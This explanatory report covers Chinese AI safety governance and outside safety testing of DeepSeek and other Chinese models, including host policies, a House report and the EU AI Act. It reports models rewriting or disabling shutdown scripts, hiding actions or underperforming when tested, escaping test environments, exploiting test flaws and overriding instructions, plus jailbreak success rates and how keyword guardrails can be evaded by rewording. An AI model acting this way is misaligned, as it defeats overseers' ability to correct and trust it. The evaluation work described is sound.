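TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week (新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). This version pays much more attention to agents, and it shows how foreign findings get into Chinese policy. A box near the front cites "industry reports" of three kinds of behaviour. Some models rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts when a user told them to stop. Some noticed they were being tested and hid what they had done or deliberately performed worse. Others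 broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and got into real systems.

TC260 names no company or researcher, but the last case closely resembles the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face that summer. Leaving out the names denies the original researchers credit, but it probably makes their evidence easier for Chinese officials to use.

Amodei published his call for a slowdown a few days before the 130-page bilingual document appeared, too late to have prompted it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks.

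TC260 now shares FAR.AI's concern that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. It also criticises closed models, because their developers alone decide on the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them. Its document, China's main one on AI safety, lists unnamed countries' use of export controls to cut off chips and software as a risk to the AI supply chain. That description covers American chip controls, which Amodei defends partly on safety grounds.

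The effect of version 3.0 depends on regulators. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework isn't mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark when supervising companies. In a Chinese version of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer mentions that the framework also lists prohibited conduct for people who download open models. The list may influence a Chinese company that builds on DeepSeek's weights, but it won't stop a criminal in another country. A lenient regulator could also point to the framework's opening principles, in which TC260 calls promoting innovation the first priority.

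### Pledges and voluntary frameworks

The AI Industry Alliance of China organised the safety commitments that DeepSeek signed in December 2024. The document resembles the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu (now Z.ai) had also signed, and foreign norms entered it almost directly through them. The alliance can't fine a company that breaks its commitments.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, works with the alliance to recruit companies for safety evaluations. In July 2025, CAICT published ratings of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. According to ChinAI, one model posed a "controllable" risk, three a low risk, nine a medium risk and two a high risk.

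CAICT anonymized the models in most of its published results, so customers know that 11 of the 15 were rated medium or high, but not which four did better. The developers may know their own results, but they face no public embarrassment. CAICT's 2026 tests offer certificates, which give developers a commercial reason to take part, but a company that expects to do badly can choose not to register.

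CAICT found some of the same weaknesses as Western testers. It examined R1's written reasoning with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and found that 6% touched on sensitive categories. Zhou and colleagues had also found R1's reasoning less safe than its answers, although CAICT's categories may include political topics. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often under attack. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises tests by a major state-affiliated think tank, evidently CAICT, in which most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The same institute ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Less than a year later, TC260 listed agents that escape control among the most prominent risks.

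The China AI Safety and Development Association has a higher profile abroad but no power to regulate developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It gives those institutes someone to contact about a dangerous finding. The association may not keep that role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, will replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

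Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a more demanding document in July 2025, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary and sets two thresholds for each dangerous ability. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. At a "red line", the developer should suspend development or release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks with similar thresholds, so a Chinese company can now adopt the idea from a domestic source.

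### How Cisco's result entered Chinese research

Chinese researchers cited the Western tests of R1 within weeks. In February 2025, Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, opened their paper *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* with Cisco's 100% attack success rate. They also cited Enkrypt AI and a study by Arrieta and colleagues. They accepted the foreign results without complaining about motives, noted that most of the tests were in English, and carried out what they believed was the first safety evaluation of R1 in Chinese.

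They used CHiSafetyBench, a set of questions they had introduced in 2024. It follows a Chinese government standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which divides risks into five groups: violations of socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and special requirements of sensitive services. None of them is specifically about weapons or hacking, though the first includes promotion of terrorism and violence.

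The benchmark's multiple-choice part tested whether models could identify risky content. R1 answered 71.4% of the questions correctly and V3 84.2%, while the best of ten other Chinese models, one of Alibaba's, scored 91.1%. The second part tested whether models would refuse risky questions. R1 refused 67.6% and V3 59.8%, while another Alibaba model refused 77.7%.

These averages combine very different refusal rates across subjects. R1 refused 94% of questions that violated official values, more than any other model in the comparison, but only 32% of those about discrimination. In one example, it suggested ways to discriminate by age. Zhang and colleagues still recorded a harm rate of 0% for R1, so they must have defined harm narrowly.

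Zhang and colleagues' follow-up therefore differed considerably from Cisco's test. Cisco used an automated jailbreak to get R1 to help with crimes, whereas the Chinese team apparently used no jailbreaks and included questions such as who owns a disputed reef in the South China Sea. A DeepSeek engineer who read only the Chinese paper would learn that R1 needed to refuse more questions about discrimination, but would learn little about how to stop Cisco's attack.

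A second Chinese study stayed closer to the original problem. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, wrote 3,100 test cases based on the same government standard, in both Chinese and English, and made a second set that added common jailbreaks. Most of the team worked at Beihang University in Beijing or at the Chinese security company 360, so it had some of the same commercial interest as Cisco. Without jailbreaks, the two DeepSeek models gave unsafe answers at these rates:

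| Risk area | V3 in Chinese | V3 in English | R1 in Chinese | R1 in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist values | 4.5% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination | 14.1% | 21.1% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Infringement of rights | 6.1% | 9.4% | 19.7% | 66.1% |
| Average | 9.3% | 12.9% | 22.5% | 62.2% |

Ying and colleagues report that DeepSeek's models were on average 21.7 percentage points less safe in English than in Chinese. Almost all of that gap comes from R1, which was about 40 points less safe in English, compared with under 4 for V3. DeepSeek may have concentrated R1's safety training on Chinese, the language that matters most to Chinese regulators. If so, domestic pressure protected Chinese users much better than foreign ones. The small gap for V3 shows that Chinese rules don't always have this effect.

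With jailbreaks, V3 gave unsafe answers 95% to 100% of the time in many categories. R1 did slightly better, at roughly 80% to 95%, as it had in Zhou and colleagues' study. Tencent's Hunyuan gave unsafe answers only 1.9% of the time, though it was a closed model and Tencent's filters may have helped it. The comparison with Hunyuan could embarrass DeepSeek in front of Chinese customers more than any comparison with Claude.

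Ying and colleagues also suggested that V3's weakness might come from low-cost training that neglected safety. Cisco had made the same guess about R1, but neither the Chinese test nor Cisco's could identify a cause.

### Two Chinese tests of DeepSeek's newer models

In autumn 2026 two Chinese organisations, Fangcun AI and Concordia AI, published evaluations of how DeepSeek's models behave as agents, including whether they resist being switched off. Fangcun AI's core members come from Tsinghua University, and AsiaOne called the group's report an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Concordia AI published its assessment about a month later, on 25 November. The two organisations tested different models under different conditions, so their results of 39% and 40% in the table are close only by coincidence.

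| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4.1-Flash, version of 17 October 2026 | V4 Pro, version of August 2026 |
| Payment from DeepSeek | None | Yes, with the fee agreed in advance |
| Resistance to shutdown | Disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent | Rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails |
| Resistance with a safeguard | 2% when told explicitly to allow shutdown | 12% with guardrails |

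Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of whether V4.1-Flash would exceed a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. It did better than earlier V4 models in several of them, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But in one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun's researchers concluded that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".

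The fall from 39% to 2% is good news for deployers, because an explicit instruction takes almost no effort to add and works with downloaded weights as well as through DeepSeek's service. But at 2%, the model would still fail in about 20 of every 1,000 shutdowns, and an attacker running the model could leave the instruction out.

Concordia AI tested V4 Pro in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its April predecessor, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI found V4 Pro substantially safer than the April model. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot, and it was much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less likely than the other developers' models. It knew a good deal of chemistry but was not the strongest of the group.

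Jailbreaks lowered V4 Pro's safety scores by 40 to 65 points. Guardrails recovered at most about 47 points in any area, so they could not fully offset the largest drops. With guardrails, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

One of the tests in this assessment may come from foreign research. Agentic-Misalignment has the same name as a set of scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025, in which models could blackmail people to avoid being replaced. If it is the same test, DeepSeek paid a Chinese organisation to use a tool from one of DeepSeek's harshest American critics.

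Both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this especially often in Agentic-Misalignment and in its shutdown tests, the source of the 40% and 12% figures. This could make the measured rates too low or too high. A model that notices a test might behave unusually well, or it might treat an artificial scenario as a game and resist a shutdown that it would accept in real use. Concordia AI checked its logs for signs of test recognition and also found that V4 Pro tended to look up answers or exploit flaws in the test environment.

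### How independent are the testers?

Fangcun received no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek. It used the public API, so anyone could repeat the tests. It ran them between 4 and 25 October, starting almost two weeks before the version it reported on came out. The early tests may have covered the older models it used for comparison.

Concordia AI has the more obvious conflict of interest, because DeepSeek paid for its assessment. The fee was fixed and DeepSeek had no say over the findings, which removes the simplest kind of pressure, but Concordia AI also advises companies on safety and could still hope for further work. Its report is most credible where it reflects badly on DeepSeek, as with the 40% figure. Its finding that safety had improved deserves more caution, but Fangcun also found improvement in DeepSeek's models without being paid, which makes Concordia AI's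 finding easier to believe.

The paid assessment was not much deeper than Fangcun's. Concordia AI also tested the model through an API and had no reported access to DeepSeek's training data or internal tests. It published its results more than three months after the date in the model's version number, 0813. An assessment that comes after a model's weights are public is too late to prevent its release, though it can still improve the next model.

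Both groups also work in China, where testers may hesitate to embarrass a national champion or criticise official policy. Neither group reported on political censorship. That omission matters little for assessing loss-of-control risk, but it means neither evaluation is a complete account of DeepSeek's problems. Foreign testers remain useful because they can publish findings that a Chinese group might not.

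Still, two Chinese groups published unfavourable figures about DeepSeek under their own names, which CAICT had mostly avoided doing. 范 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* that until then, most companies commissioning such outside audits had been American.

### What expert dialogues have produced

Chinese and Western scientists kept meeting while their governments went two years without official talks on AI safety, until May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). The clearest early result of these scientists' meetings was a joint statement from Beijing in March 2024. The signatories, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, proposed red lines for AI, such as that no system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without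 explicit human approval.

Chinese safety documents now use much of this language. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI set red lines in their framework, and TC260 has called for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk. The dialogues may have contributed, but their effect is hard to judge because Chinese experts could also have taken the ideas from published Western research.

A more recent product is Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), part of a series that sets out shared priorities for safety research. The people it names include Xu Wei of Tsinghua University, Tian Tian of the Chinese safety company RealAI and Sunny Yuqing Sun of ByteDance, as well as people from Microsoft, Meta and the Future of Life Institute. ByteDance's presence is encouraging because it develops models itself. But the priorities don't bind anyone's employer, and agreeing on what to study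 is much easier than agreeing to delay a release.

Some meetings have produced even fewer results that outsiders can check. In the summer of 2026, Bengio joined Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue Lan of Tsinghua at a safety forum in Shanghai, where the subjects included open weights and self-improving AI. Concordia AI published their main arguments, but its headlines mention no new commitments from developers.

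The most practical result so far may be a shared idea of how to test models. In 2026 the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for advanced models, chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. If European officials and Chinese developers came to accept the same evaluators, DeepSeek could get one test result that counted in both places. The company would also find it harder to dismiss a bad result as foreign hostility.

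## Pressure through hosts, business customers and the European market

Western critics can pressure the companies that distribute and use Chinese models much more easily than they can pressure the developers. Microsoft and Amazon have Western staff, customers and shareholders, and Congress can question their executives. In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company didn't let its employees use DeepSeek's app. Smith also said Microsoft kept the app out of its store because of data going back to China and content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda, Alper reported for Reuters. Microsoft was selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model at the time.

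### What a host can and cannot control

A host decides whether to list a model and can add guardrails if it does. Microsoft's filter, Azure AI Content Safety, uses separate classification models, so it can block harmful answers that R1 generates.

A host can also keep logs and close accounts. An automated attack like Cisco's should be easy to spot in those logs. Microsoft (2025) showed how its security software flags a jailbreak attempt against a hosted model and alerts the customer.

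If a model's weights are open, the host can also retrain it, which it can't do with another company's closed model. The host can test the model too and publish the results, which would help customers choose between models.

All of this applies only to the host's own copy of the model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), two congressional committees reported that the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model could be cut from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. A filter on Azure would not affect someone who paid for that change and ran the modified model elsewhere.

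### How Microsoft and Amazon listed R1

Microsoft added R1 to its cloud catalogue on 29 January 2025 (Xinhua, *Microsoft brings DeepSeek to its cloud*, 2025), nine days after DeepSeek released the model. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* states that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations" but gives no results. Microsoft turned its content filter on by default but let customers opt out. It also promised smaller versions of R1 that customers could run on their own PCs, where cloud filters would not apply.

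Amazon made R1 available a day later and left more to its customers. Its launch announcement, reprinted in BigDATAwire's *DeepSeek-R1 models now available on AWS*, recommended Amazon's guardrails but did not require them. In March, Amazon began offering R1 as a fully managed service, so customers did not have to set up servers. AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock* again "strongly" recommended guardrails and offered tools for customers to test the model themselves, but included no safety results from Amazon. Its example guardrail blocked the word "politics", which would not address ransomware.

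Microsoft's arrangement is safer for a customer in a hurry, who will probably keep the default settings. Microsoft and Amazon both dealt with the data complaint by running the model on their own servers, and Amazon said it shared no prompts or answers with model developers.

Cisco published its test on 31 January, after Microsoft and Amazon had both listed R1. Neither withdrew the model, and Amazon expanded its offering a few weeks later. But the tests affected what Microsoft told its customers. In *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, its description of R1's May 2025 update, Microsoft warns that "Microsoft and external researchers" found R1 "less aligned than other models", with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. It advises customers to consider hiding the model's written reasoning, which may be more harmful than the final answer. KELA had raised that concern in January 2025, and Zhou and colleagues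 had measured it.

This is a clear case of a company acting on outside safety research about DeepSeek, but the company was the host rather than DeepSeek, and it responded by warning buyers about the product.

### A safer version that found few users

Smith told the senators that Microsoft had also altered the model. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App* quotes him as saying that Microsoft could "change the code in the model" to remove "harmful side effects". Digital Watch's *Microsoft bans DeepSeek app for staff use* notes that he gave no technical details.

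He may have meant MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 that Microsoft retrained and published. Microsoft used about 110,000 examples on safety and on when to refuse, and about 350,000 in many languages to correct R1's slant on topics where people had reported bias.

Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports that the new model produced less harmful content than R1 on 320 requests from HarmBench, the collection Cisco had used. It also did better than R1 1776, a version that the AI search company Perplexity had retrained, and reasoned about as well as the original R1. Microsoft tested the model itself and warned that it could still be vulnerable to adversarial prompts. But the result suggests that DeepSeek could have made R1 safer without making it less capable.

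Few people seem to have wanted the safer version. Its Hugging Face page showed 284 downloads in a month, and according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page, no provider has served it there since 12 December 2025. The model's age may be the main reason, since DeepSeek had released newer models by then. Still, its release did not lead hosts to replace the original, and Microsoft itself continued to list R1-0528 with a warning.

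Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Microsoft was considering a version of DeepSeek V4, or another open model, as a cheaper option in Copilot Cowork, a tool that carries out office tasks. Some users were giving the tool hundreds of tasks a week, and the Anthropic and OpenAI models behind it could become very expensive. Microsoft said that it had fine-tuned the DeepSeek model and added safeguards, including changes to reduce bias. It also said that customers could choose whether to use the model and that their data would stay in Microsoft's cloud. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft DeepSeek*, expected the plan to draw scrutiny from the Trump administration.

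Although Microsoft had told customers that R1 was weak on safety, it was still interested in DeepSeek's next generation of models. Microsoft treated poor safeguards as a problem it should fix on its own, which is sensible for its customers but gives DeepSeek no reason to improve them.

### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* in The Record (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen used three companies as examples.

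The holiday rental company Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on each in computing and operating costs. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. DoorDash estimated that it could take six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

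The third company, Anysphere, makes Cursor, a popular programming tool. It built Cursor's main proprietary model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny, the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, a customer who had read every safety test of Moonshot's models would not have known that those tests were relevant to Cursor.

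Bot Mutiny lists the committees' five findings:

- American companies use Chinese models widely, but outsiders can't easily track this. Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading repository of open models.
- American developers offer no competitive open-weight alternative. In one recent independent ranking, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
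- Six leading Chinese developers copied American models through distillation on an industrial scale.
- Beijing uses open weights, state support and low prices to make other countries dependent on Chinese models.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of them. Some models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic.

Weak safeguards get more attention here than in the Select Committee's 2025 report on DeepSeek. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee also describe apparent misuse. Hackers broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, and public reports said the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, this is more serious evidence than another jailbreak test result would be.

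However, most of the foreword is about dependence. The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is imperfect, because DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, whereas a phone company has to send workers to its towers. The committees reply that a model is harder to find, since companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

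The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They call for an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the AI components in a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

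A bill of materials would be useful regardless of one's view of China, because when FAR.AI finds a jailbreak for a particular model, every company whose products contain that model needs to know. Neither the proposed ban nor the No Adversarial AI Act would reward developers for fixing their models. The report's recommendations fall under five headings, from building an American alternative to working with allies, and none of the headings mentions getting Chinese developers to improve their safeguards.

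Chinese commentators had dismissed the investigation months earlier. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the request politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They have a point about costs, since the committees themselves gave low cost as one of the main reasons for adoption.

### What the EU can require

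The European Union's AI Act places a legal duty on developers to test for catastrophic risk, which gives regulators a tool that American critics lack. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A free download can count as placing a model on the market, so the Act can cover Chinese developers that give their models away.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* explains that the law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

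DeepSeek's early models probably fell below that line. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, on which it built R1, are 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about a third of the threshold. A law that measured risk by computing power alone would have missed R1. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, told Out-Law in 2025 that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computing power and that the threshold should change over time.

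The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. In its published answers about the Act, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Outside testers can therefore contribute evidence that leads to a legal duty, for example by showing that a model carries out cyberattacks as an agent.

### Open models and modified models

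The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as keeping technical documentation for regulators. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so DeepSeek would have to test such a model even if it used an MIT licence.

Some Chinese developers may also lose the exemption because of their licence terms. The House committees report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a licence with conditions like these is not fully open.

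A European company that modifies a Chinese model usually takes on few of the developer's duties. Under the same guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. By the formula above, retraining V3 once on 460,000 examples, as many as Microsoft used for MAI-DS-R1, would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, assuming 2,000 tokens per example. That is less than one five-thousandth of the threshold. The rule spares small companies a heavy burden, but it also lets someone train away a model's refusals without becoming responsible for the result under this part of the Act. Other laws would still apply to what they did with the model.

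If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, however, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans as the model's provider. If a Chinese developer excluded the whole EU in its licence, its European business customers could take on duties that they have little ability to meet, and they would have a strong reason to choose another model.

### Enforcement and the Code of Practice

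The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, order a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, such as R1, into compliance. The duties applied to DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 from the day those models reached the EU market.

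A recall could remove a model from European hosts, but not from people's own machines. Collecting a fine from a company with no European office could also be hard, as European privacy regulators found when they tried to enforce their own rules. The Commission probably has the most leverage over companies like Microsoft, which do too much business in Europe to keep offering a recalled model.

Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice or by other means the law allows. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but no Chinese developer. One may have joined since.

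The code would require DeepSeek to do much more than it has usually done in public. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), a signatory must write a safety framework and submit a report on the model to the EU's AI Office before release. It must give independent evaluators free access, let them publish their findings, and not retaliate against those who test in good faith. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case people get around the safeguards.

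That margin is especially demanding for open-weight models. A developer that knows someone can remove most refusals for $4,400 can't reasonably count those refusals as full protection. It would have to show that the model is acceptable without them, the standard Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI proposed in 2025. But it can easily give evaluators access, because anyone can download the model.

### Will users go elsewhere?

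Because every host can offer the same weights, a customer who dislikes one host's filter can switch to another host, which OpenRouter makes especially easy. Azure customers may not have to switch, since Microsoft lets them opt out of its filter.

This objection applies strongly to criminals but much less to ordinary businesses. A company whose email assistant might forward its passwords to an attacker wants protection, so it has no reason to look for a laxer host. It also controls much of the risk itself. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model act on its own by giving it access to files or the ability to run code. A deployer can limit that access whichever host it uses and can add guardrails like those that helped in Concordia AI's tests.

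Price is a harder problem for critics. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start. That is too sweeping, since Airbnb kept its data on American servers and Microsoft added safeguards, but both companies still used the cheap Chinese models. Critics are therefore more likely to persuade a company to add a filter than to pay several times as much for an American model.

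A filter protects that company's users but puts no pressure on the developer. To apply pressure, hosts would have to tie something the developer wants to its safety work. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, could refuse to list a new model until its developer publishes jailbreak results, a condition they did not set when they listed R1 within ten days of its release. A host that did this alone would mostly lose business to the others, but a developer that wants foreign companies to use its models would find it harder to ignore a rule shared by the largest hosts. Competition law might limit what the hosts could agree on, and developers could still distribute the weights elsewhere.

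Critics of bans argue that a country that stops buying from a developer also loses its influence as a customer. That influence is small for now in cases like Airbnb's, because Alibaba would lose a prominent user but no revenue if Airbnb dropped Qwen. A ban on federal use may still be justified on security grounds.

The new licences could change this. The House chairmen see them as a trap that makes a model cheap to adopt but expensive to keep. But a company that has to negotiate a licence can also withhold payment and use the contract to ask for safety tests, fixes for known jailbreaks and notice of serious incidents. DoorDash would have a fairly strong position because it can replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. A ban that also covered private companies would remove this influence just as they were beginning to gain it.

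## What Chinese developers had changed by December 2026, and why

Hosts such as Microsoft protected their own customers and left DeepSeek to decide whether to make changes itself. By December 2026 DeepSeek had changed a good deal. It released R1 in January 2025 with almost no safety information, and less than two years later it published a policy that lets it withhold a model's weights. Its newer models also did better than older ones on several safety tests. Changes in policy and changes in the models need separate evidence, because a company can change either one without the other.

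| Date | What DeepSeek released or published | What testers found in the models |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1, with a paper that has no section on safety | Weak refusals, especially under jailbreaks |
| September 2025 | A safety evaluation of R1 and V3 in *Nature* | R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak |
| April 2026 | V4 Pro | It refused every direct request from FAR.AI, but an old jailbreak still worked |
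| August 2026 | An update of V4 Pro | Substantially safer than April's version, but jailbreaks still greatly reduced its safety |
| October 2026 | An update of V4.1-Flash | Better than earlier V4 models, but it still disabled shutdown software in some tests |
| December 2026 | A risk policy | No results yet for a model released under it |

### The evaluation in *Nature*

The table of contents in DeepSeek's technical paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1*, covers training, distillation and test scores, but not safety. A month earlier, the company had signed the Chinese industry pledge to test its models for severe threats and be open about their limits.

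In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, and DeepSeek's first published safety evaluation appeared with it. The journal's referees had some influence on this; according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to their comments by clarifying, among other things, how safe R1 was. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that without this kind of openness it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks.

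In the evaluation, DeepSeek explained that the guardrails on its own service first compare each user message with a list of keywords. If a message matches, the service sends the conversation to V3 with a set of written safety standards, and V3's verdict determines whether the service withdraws the answer.

DeepSeek then tested its models with and without these guardrails. It wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. For a second test, it combined the questions with jailbreak prompts from a collection of 2,232. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

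| Model | Without a jailbreak | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without guardrails | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with guardrails | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 without guardrails | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| V3 with guardrails | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* reported that R1 became "relatively unsafe" without its external guardrails. DeepSeek put GPT-4o in the same category because both models gave unsafe answers to more than 20% of the ordinary questions. Under jailbreaks, however, R1 without guardrails gave unsafe answers 86% of the time, almost three times as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek's own test therefore confirmed the main Western finding about R1.

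It also found R1 much easier to jailbreak than V3, but Zhou and colleagues had found R1 somewhat harder. R1's vulnerability evidently depends on the kind of jailbreak.

The results with guardrails look excellent, but the guardrails also led to frequent refusals. R1's service refused 27% of the ordinary questions, while Claude refused under 4%. Under jailbreaks, R1's service refused 87%. The figures for other companies' models include any filters those companies used, so they are comparable to the figures for DeepSeek's guarded service, but not to those for its bare weights.

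The guardrails may also be easier to evade than 4.3% suggests. DeepSeek attached its jailbreaks to the original questions, so the service could still find any keywords those questions contained. Cisco's attack reworded the requests, and if the new wording contains none of the keywords, V3 never reviews the conversation. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on a Springer Nature community site, calls the safety evaluation very thorough but points out that it used only static tests, whereas malicious users look for new ways to attack. FAR.AI's later attacks on V4 Pro succeeded through DeepSeek's own API, so either the API lacked these guardrails or they did not stop the attacks.

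DeepSeek also used HarmBench, the collection Cisco had drawn its 50 requests from. Without guardrails, R1 was safe on only 35% of the requests. When DeepSeek judged only the final answer, the score rose to 58%. KELA had warned about this problem with R1's visible reasoning, as had Zhou and colleagues, and DeepSeek's figures suggest that it was large.

DeepSeek blamed R1's low HarmBench score on copyright requests, because the model readily wrote out song lyrics. But those requests make up only a quarter of HarmBench's 400 text requests, so if DeepSeek used the full set, they account for at most 25 of the 65 points that R1 lost.

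DeepSeek's own questions cover 28 subjects, including cybercrime, gambling, marriage ethics, and "cults and superstition". None of the subjects is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control. The results DeepSeek published in 2025 were therefore mainly about harmful content, while AI safety organisations worried more about catastrophic risk.

The evaluation taught outsiders more about R1 but did not change the model's weights. DeepSeek advised developers building services on R1 to add similar guardrails.

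### Changes in the models

DeepSeek's models became somewhat safer during 2026. Concordia AI found that the August version of V4 Pro was safer than the April version, and AsiaOne reported that Fangcun AI had also found improvement in October's V4.1-Flash.

Most of these improvements concern how a model behaves when it acts for itself or tries to influence someone. There is less sign of progress on the main Western complaint, that an attacker could easily get the models to help with crimes. Jailbreaks still greatly reduced the August version's safety. *Security Stress Test* had found that the old V3.2 jailbreak still worked on April's version, and neither group is reported to have tried it on August's.

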